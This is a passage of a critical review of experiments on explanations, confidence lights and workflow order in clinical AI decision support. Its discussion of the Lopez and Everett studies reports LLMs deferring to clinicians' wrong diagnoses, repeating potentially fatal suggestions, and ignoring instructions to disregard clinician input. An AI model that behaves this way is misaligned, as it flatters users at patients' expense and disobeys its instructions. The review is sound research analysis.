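The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heatmaps reduced that loss by 2.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the ordinary model, heatmaps raised accuracy by 1.5 points. If many clinicians had used the heatmaps to detect the bias, the gain should have been much larger with the biased model than with the ordinary one.

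One reason for the failure may be that clinicians were not looking for bias. Two-thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. Jabbour also points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. The heatmap did not refer to age, so the clinician had to notice that the colour was on bone and not lung, work out that the model might be using bone density as a sign of age, and conclude that its prediction was worthless.

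Even a clinician who managed all this would not know the diagnosis, because many people over 80 do have pneumonia. She would have to ignore the prediction and diagnose the patient from the remaining evidence, and clinicians in this trial got about a quarter of diagnoses wrong when they worked without AI.

A smaller study found a similarly modest effect for heatmaps with an ordinary model. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The last increase was not significant, and part of it could have come from seeing the same scans a third time.

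### Local and global explanations of chest X-rays

A local explanation gives reasons for one prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model works in general. Jackson and colleagues report that local explanations were more effective in the studies that compared the two. In one of these, a 2024 radiology experiment, 220 US physicians each interpreted eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six and wrong on two.

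Some of the physicians saw a local explanation, with boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The researchers called this a global explanation, though it is also close to showing a similar case.

When the advice was right, physicians shown the boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown the typical X-ray. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% with the boxes and 26.1% with the typical X-ray, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The boxes therefore helped physicians use good advice but did not visibly protect them against bad advice. Physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with boxes, and adopted it more readily whether it was right or wrong.

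Jackson and colleagues count this experiment among the three in which explanations increased acceptance of wrong advice. That is doubtful, because no group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can only compare the two kinds of explanation with each other. It also provides no evidence about faithfulness, since radiologists drew the boxes and chose the typical X-rays by hand. A real model's heatmap would often be less tidy, and perhaps less persuasive.

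### Generated explanations for lay people and physicians

In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three experienced doctors became significantly more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were given when they reviewed LLM-written explanations, although 5% to 30% of the LLM's outputs contained potential errors. This early evidence suggests that generated explanations make a diagnosis more convincing, but three doctors are a very small sample.

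In a much larger test, Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that was right on ten and wrong on two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the AI's answer and stated confidence alone, or those plus a heatmap, similar images or a generated explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy with the AI, in percentage points.

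| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Generated explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The forms of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, and the loss was 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain in every row. An explanation that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones would increase the gain in the first column and shrink the loss in the second, but none of the three did both. People seem to have followed the AI more closely without getting better at telling when it was right.

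Generated explanations score higher in the overall column only because the AI was right on ten of the 12 photographs. Compared with the answer alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, people would do better with the answer alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. The differences between the forms are also uncertain, because the extra loss with generated explanations was only just significant and Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy.

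Three dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people were still about 12 points more accurate with generated text than with a heatmap. MIT IMES's own account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians identified the skin disease in a photograph, choosing from hundreds of possibilities. The AI was right about 79% of the time. It raised the physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points when they saw only its answer and by 17.7 points when they also saw a generated explanation, but the difference between these gains could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any form of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians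 resisted the AI's errors.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the physicians had few right answers to lose. On their own, they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. The AI was wrong in roughly 380 of their cases. If they were equally accurate on those, they would have started with about 44 right answers, or 11 for each of the four displays. A physician who switched from one wrong disease to the AI's wrong disease would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Lay people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so bad advice could lower their accuracy much more.

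To allow for the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues also gave it to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This is better evidence that training helps. However, one measure counted people as "deferential" if they were wrong every time the AI was wrong, which would include a student who ignored the AI and didn't know the answers.

### What happened to confidence

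Physicians can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians' confidence rose significantly with heatmaps (by 2.8 points) and generated explanations (by 3.5 points), but not with the AI's answer alone, which produced the largest gain in accuracy.

Generated explanations brought the physicians' confidence more into line with their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with these explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. The improvement persisted when the AI was wrong, but in those cases the explanations made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

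A correlation is a limited measure of calibration, though. If every physician were 30 points too confident, the most confident could still be the most accurate, and the correlation would be high. The result suggests that the explanations helped to separate stronger answers from weaker ones, but it doesn't rule out general overconfidence.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

When an LLM makes the diagnosis itself, the instructions it receives can affect both the explanation and the answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses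 with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the LLM's errors. Their own figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the LLM don't support this:

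| Format | LLM's diagnosis right, explanation right | LLM's diagnosis right, explanation wrong | LLM's diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists agreed with a wrong diagnosis from the LLM about as often after reading its step-by-step reasoning as they did with almost no explanation. The reasoning seems protective only when compared with a list of five diagnoses. Radiologists shown the list agreed with the LLM's wrong first choice in 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

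Radiologists also agreed with the LLM's correct diagnosis in 94.0% of cases where its reasoning was wrong. This is evidence against the idea that they accepted or rejected advice because of its reasoning. They may have recognised the diagnosis themselves. The study did not record their initial answers, so the figures do not separate radiologists who followed the LLM from those who would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

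Some of the extra accuracy came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, on 15 with the short answer, and on 13 with the first choice on its list. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically. But the advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, radiologists were about equally accurate with the reasoning (94.0%) and the list (95.8%). That analysis leaves out the cases in which the format could have mattered most, so it doesn't settle whether step-by-step reasoning itself improves accuracy.

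Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that an LLM's step-by-step reasoning, even when written before the answer, can misrepresent how the model reached its decision. This makes the reasoning a poor way to verify the decision.

### When an explanation exposes an error

These experiments don't support the general claim that explanations help clinicians catch errors. Explanations can help when they reveal a mistake that the reader can check. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that it treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that a patient would soon die. Anyone can see that this would fail in a hospital where priests visit more patients.

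However, reviewers found that flaw when they had time to study the model's behaviour across many patients. A clinician with one patient sees one explanation, and it may look the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the variables that contribute most to a model's correct predictions may also contribute most to its incorrect ones. If "age, creatinine and blood pressure" appears beside nearly every high-risk score, it can't help a clinician much in deciding which scores to believe.

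In one case from the dermatology experiments, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote this explanation: "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. A reader who checked the statement against the photograph could confirm it and become more convinced of the wrong diagnosis.

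Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and gives a plausible explanation for 76 of its right answers and 18 of its 20 wrong ones. Of the 94 answers with a plausible explanation, 76 are right, or 81%, so knowing that an explanation is plausible barely helps the clinician judge whether the answer is right. Now suppose the explanations contain a visible mistake in 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 4 of the 80 right ones. Answers without a visible mistake are then right 90% of the time and answers with one only 25% of the time, so a clinician would have good reason to treat the two groups differently.

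The biased model in the JAMA trial shows that making a mistake visible is not enough if readers don't recognise it. An explanation is most likely to help when it states a fact that the clinician can check against something she knows independently, and when an error in that fact would clearly affect the advice. The weight in the apixaban case would be such a fact, but most clinicians could not use a coloured patch of bone in this way.

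Explanations might still be worth showing where clinicians ignore good advice. Hildt describes a randomised trial in which software analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number the dispatchers recognised. Hildt thinks the lack of any explanation may have been one reason, along with poor training and false alarms, though no study has tested this. If she is right, an explanation could save lives just by making the alerts more persuasive, provided the alerts were reliable enough.

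### One explanation for several sources

Some parts of a mixed-source recommendation can be explained more faithfully than others. The software can explain the apixaban rule exactly by listing the criteria it counted and the values it used. Greengrass notes that people can examine transparent rules and established clinical scores directly, so reading them can be part of checking. A complex risk model can be explained only with an approximate list of variables. If an LLM then merges the two explanations into one paragraph, evidence blending also hides this difference.

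The LLM may also start from the conclusion and find reasons to support it. GPT-4V wrote reasons for melanoma when the image model had wrongly predicted melanoma. An LLM that receives "2.5 mg twice daily" and a patient's record could collect everything that seems to favour a low dose, including the bleeding score that the rule never used. If two sources disagreed, it could leave out the one that didn't support the dose. None of these experiments tested a paragraph that combined a rule, a record and a risk score, but readers who rarely caught errors in a single model's explanation would probably find it harder to catch them in such a paragraph.

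Developers could check some of these reasons by changing one input at a time. In the apixaban case, changing the bleeding score from high to low leaves the dose at 2.5 mg, so bleeding risk was not a reason for the dose. Changing the weight from 58 kg to 66 kg raises the dose to 5 mg, so weight was a reason. The method can miss reasons when a patient meets all three criteria, because changing any one of them would leave the dose at 2.5 mg even though all three counted towards it.

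Such a check would remove the false reason from the paragraph but leave the outdated weight of 58 kg, because the software did use it. A completely faithful explanation can therefore still support the wrong dose.

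## Experiments with the order of advice, warnings and confidence signals

Besides explaining the advice, designers can change when it appears and whether it comes with a warning. For example, they can ask clinicians for their own answer first, or mark doubtful advice in red. Both measures aim to stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice, but they take time and may lead clinicians to reject correct advice.

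### How much accuracy falls when advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

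| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

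These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did because, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports, nobody read the mammograms without AI. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 50% of the time on their own, the correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 30. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists trust the AI more.

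Radiologists may make such errors partly because they search less carefully when an AI finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists also fixed their eyes on the images less often and for less time.

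Training does not seem to prevent automation bias. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

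Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

The average probably understates the effect in the three cases with errors. If those cases account for all of the adjusted difference, physicians lost about 28 points on each. Consulting the LLM was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants did so. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering flawed advice, and the effect on physicians who read it may have been larger.

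Like the mammography experiment, this trial had no group without AI, so it shows that physicians do worse with flawed advice than with good advice, but not that they would have done better without any advice. Sánchez, whose review covers both experiments, concludes that studies of this kind do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### A traffic light beside each recommendation

A display could show clinicians which recommendations deserve the most scrutiny. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the mammography researchers suggested showing how confident the system is in each output. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea with 72 AI-trained physicians.

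Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a two-part nudge, a cue meant to change behaviour without restricting choices. The first part stated how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests. The second gave each recommendation a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light.

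Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much.

The abstract gives only one score for all six cases, so readers can't tell whether the nudge improved appropriate reliance. The nudge might have raised scores by about 15 points in the three cases with wrong advice and left the others unchanged. Or it might have raised them by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 when it was right. Both patterns give an average gain of roughly 7.6 points, but the second could lower scores overall in a clinic where the advice was usually right.

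It's also unclear which part of the nudge helped. The accuracy statement described ChatGPT's performance on standard tests, but half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. If the statement had said 90%, for example, a physician would have expected fewer than one error in six cases, but three were wrong. So the statement could have made some physicians too trusting, while the lights made them more careful.

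### How the lights can be wrong

The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a registry site, describes how the software chooses the colour. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software takes the average:

- **Red** means that the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests.
- **Orange** means that it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
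- **Green** means that all three models are 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 80%. Confidence ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% from three models average 75%, which gives a red light. If the third rating is 70% instead, the average is 85% and the light turns orange. The colour can therefore depend on a single model's rating, and a physician who sees only the average can't tell whether the ratings varied widely or were all moderate.

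Averaging is meant to prevent one badly calibrated model from determining the light's colour, but it doesn't help much if all three make the same mistake. One of the three, GPT-5.1, is also part of the system that gives the advice. In the apixaban case, all three would probably use the same outdated weight and support the lower dose. The light could then be green, and a clinician who might have checked the weight would have less reason to do so.

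Planted errors are probably easier for the models to detect than errors that arise naturally. When researchers insert a mistake into a recommendation, GPT-5.1 rates a conclusion it did not reach. In ordinary use, it would rate its own conclusion, and whatever led it to a mistake could also lead it to give a high confidence rating. The lights may therefore work less well in practice than in the trial.

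A signal that detects errors equally well in both settings would still produce far more false alarms in a clinic, where errors are rarer. Suppose it shows red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones:

| | Half of the advice is wrong, as in the trial | 5% of the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong advice with a red light | 400 | 40 |
| Right advice with a red light | 50 | 95 |
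| Share of red lights that are correct | 89% | 30% |
| Wrong advice without a red light | 100 | 10 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold for any imperfect signal. In the second column, 70% of the red lights appear beside correct advice. Clinicians who reject everything marked red would lose 95 good recommendations to avoid 40 bad ones. If they learn to ignore red lights instead, the signal won't help them avoid the bad ones.

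Researchers could show a third group randomly chosen colours to test whether physicians responded to the signal's accuracy or just became more careful. If that group improved as much as the group with real ratings, a general warning would probably work as well, and hospitals would not need to pay for three LLMs to rate every recommendation.

### AI first or clinician first

Designers can also choose whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first. A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, giving it too much weight and adjusting too little afterwards. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

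In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into a customised version of GPT-4 and saw its analysis before giving their own. In the clinician-first group, physicians answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers.

The system could also synthesise the two opinions in a table that listed the possible diagnoses, showed whether each came from the clinician, the AI or both, and summarised the evidence for and against it. The clinician-first group saw this table as soon as the AI had responded, while the AI-first group could choose to view it later. Physicians could then discuss the case with the system.

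| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources | 75% | Not compared |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% | 11.5 minutes |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% | 10.5 minutes |
| AI alone | 87% | Not compared |

Both groups with AI scored significantly higher than clinicians without it. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

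This result is only weak evidence against asking clinicians to answer first, because the AI alone scored higher than the clinicians alone. Anything that made clinicians follow the AI more closely would therefore tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive when it comes before the clinician has finished thinking. With a less accurate AI, that persuasiveness could make the AI-first order worse.

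The trial doesn't report separate results for right and wrong AI opinions, so it can't settle this. In the clinician-first group, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after physicians saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12, so the AI sometimes led physicians away from better answers.

Some of the improvement may also have come from clinicians reconsidering their answers. The 75% score came from the clinician-first group's initial answers, and no group revised its answers without AI for comparison. But a second attempt is unlikely to explain the AI-first group's advantage, because that group did not answer twice in the same way.

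### What the synthesis added

Everett and colleagues credit the customised system with much of the improvement. In an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians who used an ordinary LLM did not score significantly higher than those without one, although the LLM alone did well. This supports their view, but 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

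Even if the customised system caused the difference, the synthesis may not have been the reason. The AI-first group didn't have to look at it, and the system failed to show it in 10% of clinician-first cases. A better test would give two groups the same AI opinion and show only one of them the synthesis.

The synthesis is still one of the closest things in these experiments to a display that keeps sources distinct and helps the clinician compare them. But the label "both" is informative only if the clinician and the AI reached the diagnosis separately. In the clinician-first group, the AI already had the physician's answers. It may have repeated the physician's own diagnosis, and the physician could then count her opinion twice, much as a clinician might count a risk score twice.

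Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases after the trial and found signs that the clinician's answers had influenced the AI's. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the clinician's answers first, and in 3% when it gave its opinion first. The AI evidently did not always follow its instructions to disregard the clinician's input.

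### Clinicians do change their first answers

Several experiments suggest that physicians are quite willing to change an answer they have already given, although one worry about the clinician-first order is that people might defend their first answer. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with possible heart disease, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care and could revise each answer after seeing output from GPT-4.

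Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman, a gain of about 0.7 questions out of four in each group. The study randomised only the patient's appearance, so no control group revised its answers without AI. All the physicians saw the same clinical case.

On the first question, only 12% of physicians initially gave the right answer, sending the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose an urgent stress test within two to three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department during the study, which helped many physicians correct their answer. But when the researchers tried the same question on versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. In those cases, the AI would have agreed with physicians who had wrongly chosen the test.

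Doctors in other specialties also revise their answers. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, evaluators adjusted 57% of their decisions about lung cancer and 47% of those about liver cancer after seeing an AI's advice, though some of these changes may have been for the worse.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* shows the benefit of correct advice more clearly. Emergency physicians read chest X-rays for pneumothorax, or air around the lung, before seeing an AI's result. They missed some subtle cases at first, but after the AI's alert they ordered a CT scan for about two-thirds of those patients. The AI was right in every case, so the experiment can't show whether reading the X-rays first would have protected the physicians from being misled by a false alert.

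### How a clinician's answer can steer the AI

In the "tool to teammate" trial, the AI tended to repeat the clinician's diagnoses, but the sample was small and came from one system. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on a much larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight LLMs. The study had no human participants. The researchers wrote the clinician's input in advance so that they could control what each LLM saw.

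Each LLM first analysed a case alone. It then analysed the same case with either an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps or a misleading list that left out the correct diagnosis. The misleading list also included potentially harmful next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest. The LLMs were still instructed to do their own analysis.

Good input helped every LLM, raising the share of analyses that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The expert's list already contained that diagnosis, so an LLM could improve by copying it, and Lopez and colleagues can't say how much of the gain reflects better reasoning. Misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, but the effect ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model.

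The LLMs also repeated dangerous suggestions. The researchers ran each case 20 times and counted a suggestion as repeated if it appeared in any run. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. The newer models repeated fewer, with GPT-5 at 26% and Gemini 3 Pro at 11%, both on high reasoning settings. None of the three was safe enough to be the only check on a clinician's plan.

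In another test, the LLM had already chosen a diagnosis when the simulated clinician argued for a different one. This makes it possible to calculate counterparts of RAIR and RSR for the LLM's reliance on the clinician:

| LLM | LLM wrong, clinician right: switched to the right diagnosis | LLM right, clinician wrong: kept the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-5, no extra reasoning | 86% | 54% |
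| GPT-5, most extra reasoning | 26% | 94% |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking version | 12% | 93% |

GPT-4o agreed with the clinician almost every time, so its agreement would be nearly useless as a second opinion. GPT-5 with extra reasoning usually kept its diagnosis whether or not the clinician was right. This makes it more useful for catching the clinician's mistakes but harder to correct when it is wrong.

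### Keeping both opinions independent

The LLM's opinion is not independent if the software passes it the clinician's answer, and the clinician's is not independent if she sees the LLM's answer before giving her own. To keep both opinions independent, the software has to let the LLM analyse the case without her answer and hide the result until she has committed to her own.

Suppose a clinician is right in 70 of 100 cases and an LLM is right 80% of the time, whether or not the clinician is right. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time. The second column shows what happens if the LLM instead copies the clinician's answer in half of all cases and analyses the rest as before.

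| | Answer withheld from the LLM | LLM copies the answer half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they agree | 59 | 79.5 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 95% | 79% |
| Clinician's 30 errors that the LLM corrects | 24 | 12 |

Agreement between the clinician and the LLM is a strong sign that the answer is right if they formed their opinions independently. If the LLM sometimes copies her answer, agreement is more common but a much weaker sign, and the LLM offers a correct alternative for only half as many of her mistakes. The numbers are illustrative, and real opinions are never completely independent, because some cases are hard for both.

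Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow for LLMs that agree too readily, in which the LLM gives its analysis before the clinician enters her own. This keeps her analysis from influencing the LLM's, but she can still anchor on the LLM's answer if the software shows it immediately. The software would avoid both problems if it generated the LLM's answer first but hid it until she had entered hers. A synthesis could then compare the two independent analyses.

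Withholding the clinician's typed answer may not hide her opinion from an LLM that also reads the patient's record. The record might include a referral letter with her suspected diagnosis or a prescription she has just drafted. Developers would have to exclude such conclusions from the LLM's first analysis, although some earlier diagnoses are also essential medical history.

They should not exclude new facts. In the apixaban case, "the patient weighs 66 kg today" should change the advice, while "I intend to prescribe 5 mg" should not. An LLM that resists every contradiction would be hard to correct when its information is out of date. Withholding the intended dose would not help if the clinician and the software had both used the old weight.

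If the LLM must see the clinician's opinion, software can reduce that opinion's influence. Lopez and colleagues added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's reasoning. Misleading input had lowered the share of GPT-5's analyses that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The statement closed this gap without removing the benefit of expert input, but GPT-5 still repeated many of the potentially fatal suggestions.

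Another safeguard was to keep only suggestions that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs. Across all LLMs, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that they repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The filter kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful suggestions but removed 20.5%. Running every case many times would also add cost and possibly delay.

### What forced checking costs

A display forces checking when the clinician has to do something before she can accept the advice, such as giving her own answer, opening a source or confirming a value. In Sánchez's framework, a well-calibrated clinician also forms her own hypotheses before consulting the AI. No trial in this section both compared forced with optional checking and reported separate results for right and wrong advice.

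The clinician-first group in the "tool to teammate" trial is the nearest example. These physicians took about a minute longer per case than the AI-first group, though this could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. For a clinician seeing 20 patients a day, that would add about half an hour.

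The comparison may understate the extra time needed in practice, because ordinary software might take less time than the trial's AI-first procedure, which included a long analysis and optional discussion. LLM assistance doesn't always save time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer than those who did not.

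Forced checking can also reduce the benefit of good advice. It improves accuracy in contested decisions, where the clinician and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right, only if

(1 − q) × w > q × r

where q is the share of contested decisions in which the AI is right, w is the fall in acceptance of wrong advice, and r is the fall in acceptance of right advice.

Suppose clinicians normally accept 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, and a forced check reduces these figures to 70% and 30%. Acceptance of wrong advice then falls by 30 points (w) and acceptance of right advice by 10 (r), so the check improves accuracy only if the AI is right in fewer than 75% of contested decisions. In the CORA experiment with dermatology physicians, the AI was right in 78% of these decisions, so at these invented rates an additional check would have lost slightly more right answers than it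 gained.

Accuracy measures count all errors equally, however. If following wrong advice did three times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the same check would be worthwhile whenever the AI was right in fewer than 90% of contested decisions. This favours forced checks for dangerous drugs and irreversible procedures. For minor reminders, the extra time and the rejected good advice are harder to justify.

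Clinicians' annoyance could reduce the benefit further. Nordic's *You can't nudge your way out of a clinical judgment problem*, a consultancy's blog post and therefore a weak source, reports that clinicians override between 55% and 98% of medication alerts. Many of these overrides may be sensible, for example when a specialist combines two drugs deliberately. But if a compulsory check rarely finds anything, clinicians might start clicking through it without thinking. The post also reports that nudges changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in academic studies but by only 1.4 points in trials run by two large US nudge units. If the traffic light's effect shrank by the same proportion outside the laboratory, the gain would be little more than one point.

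A forced check is more likely to be worthwhile if it requires a specific fact when that fact could change the advice. Suppose a hospital writes 1,000 apixaban prescriptions, and for 50 of them the recorded weight is old and a plausible change would alter the dose. Weighing a patient takes a minute. If all five weight-related dosing errors are among those 50, weighing only those patients takes 10 minutes per error found, compared with 200 minutes if staff weigh everyone. For those 50 patients, the software would withhold its dose recommendation until someone entered today's weight, so the check would not depend on the clinician doubting the advice.

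## Prototypes and usability tests of interfaces that keep sources distinct

An interface can keep sources distinct only if the underlying software has kept their provenance from the start. For example, if one program passes "58 kg" to another without the date it was recorded, the second program can't detect that the weight is old and prompt for a new one.

Several research teams have built interfaces that keep sources distinct. Their tests mostly measured what clinicians thought of the interfaces, and a high usability score does not show that clinicians make better decisions.

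### From a stored value to a statement on the screen

Preserving provenance takes five steps:

1. The software stores the origin of each value with the value itself: who or what produced it, when, and in which document.
2. It labels each statement by type, so that the reader knows whether someone recorded it, a rule produced it, a model calculated it or an LLM inferred it.
3. It links each statement to the exact passage or value behind it, and shows the author and date.
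4. It compares the sources and shows any conflict that would change the advice.
5. It keeps the first screen short and shows further detail when the clinician asks for it.

In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) propose storing the authors, date, source type, strength of evidence, exact section and version for each guideline or study. They have not built or tested the framework.

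The labels in step 2 are useful because each type of statement calls for a different check:

| Type | Example | What the reader needs to see | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Weight 58 kg | Who entered it and when | Weigh the patient |
| Rule | Two of three criteria mean 2.5 mg | Document, version and the condition it covers | Read the drug's label |
| Calculated | Bleeding risk "high" | Model, inputs and their dates | Check the inputs |
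| Inferred | High bleeding risk supports a lower dose | That an LLM wrote it, and from what information | Look for a source that supports it |

The label also has to stay with the statement. If an LLM reads a patient's weight in a scanned letter and the software stores it with the measured weights, the next program to use it will treat it as a measurement.

In step 4, the software has to select which conflicts are worth showing. Two recorded weights of 66 kg and 67 kg disagree, but the apixaban dose is the same with either. The software can run the dosing rule once with each value and alert the clinician only if the results differ. This won't work for conflicts that no rule covers, such as two notes that give different reasons why a patient stopped taking a drug.

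### What FHIR Provenance stores

FHIR is a standard for exchanging health data, published by the organisation HL7. It divides a record into units called resources, such as one weight measurement or one prescription. HL7's *Resource Provenance*, here in the draft for the standard's sixth release, defines a companion record that describes where a resource came from. For the apixaban recommendation, it could look like this:

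| Field | What it stores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The item whose origin the record describes | Recommendation of 2.5 mg |
| Occurred | When the activity took place | Today, 9:40 |
| Recorded | When the software saved or updated the provenance | Today, 9:41 |
| Activity | What happened | Creation |
| Agent | Who or what took part | The dosing software |
| Entity | What the activity used, and in which role | Weight of 58 kg, as a source |
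| Signature | A digital signature | None |

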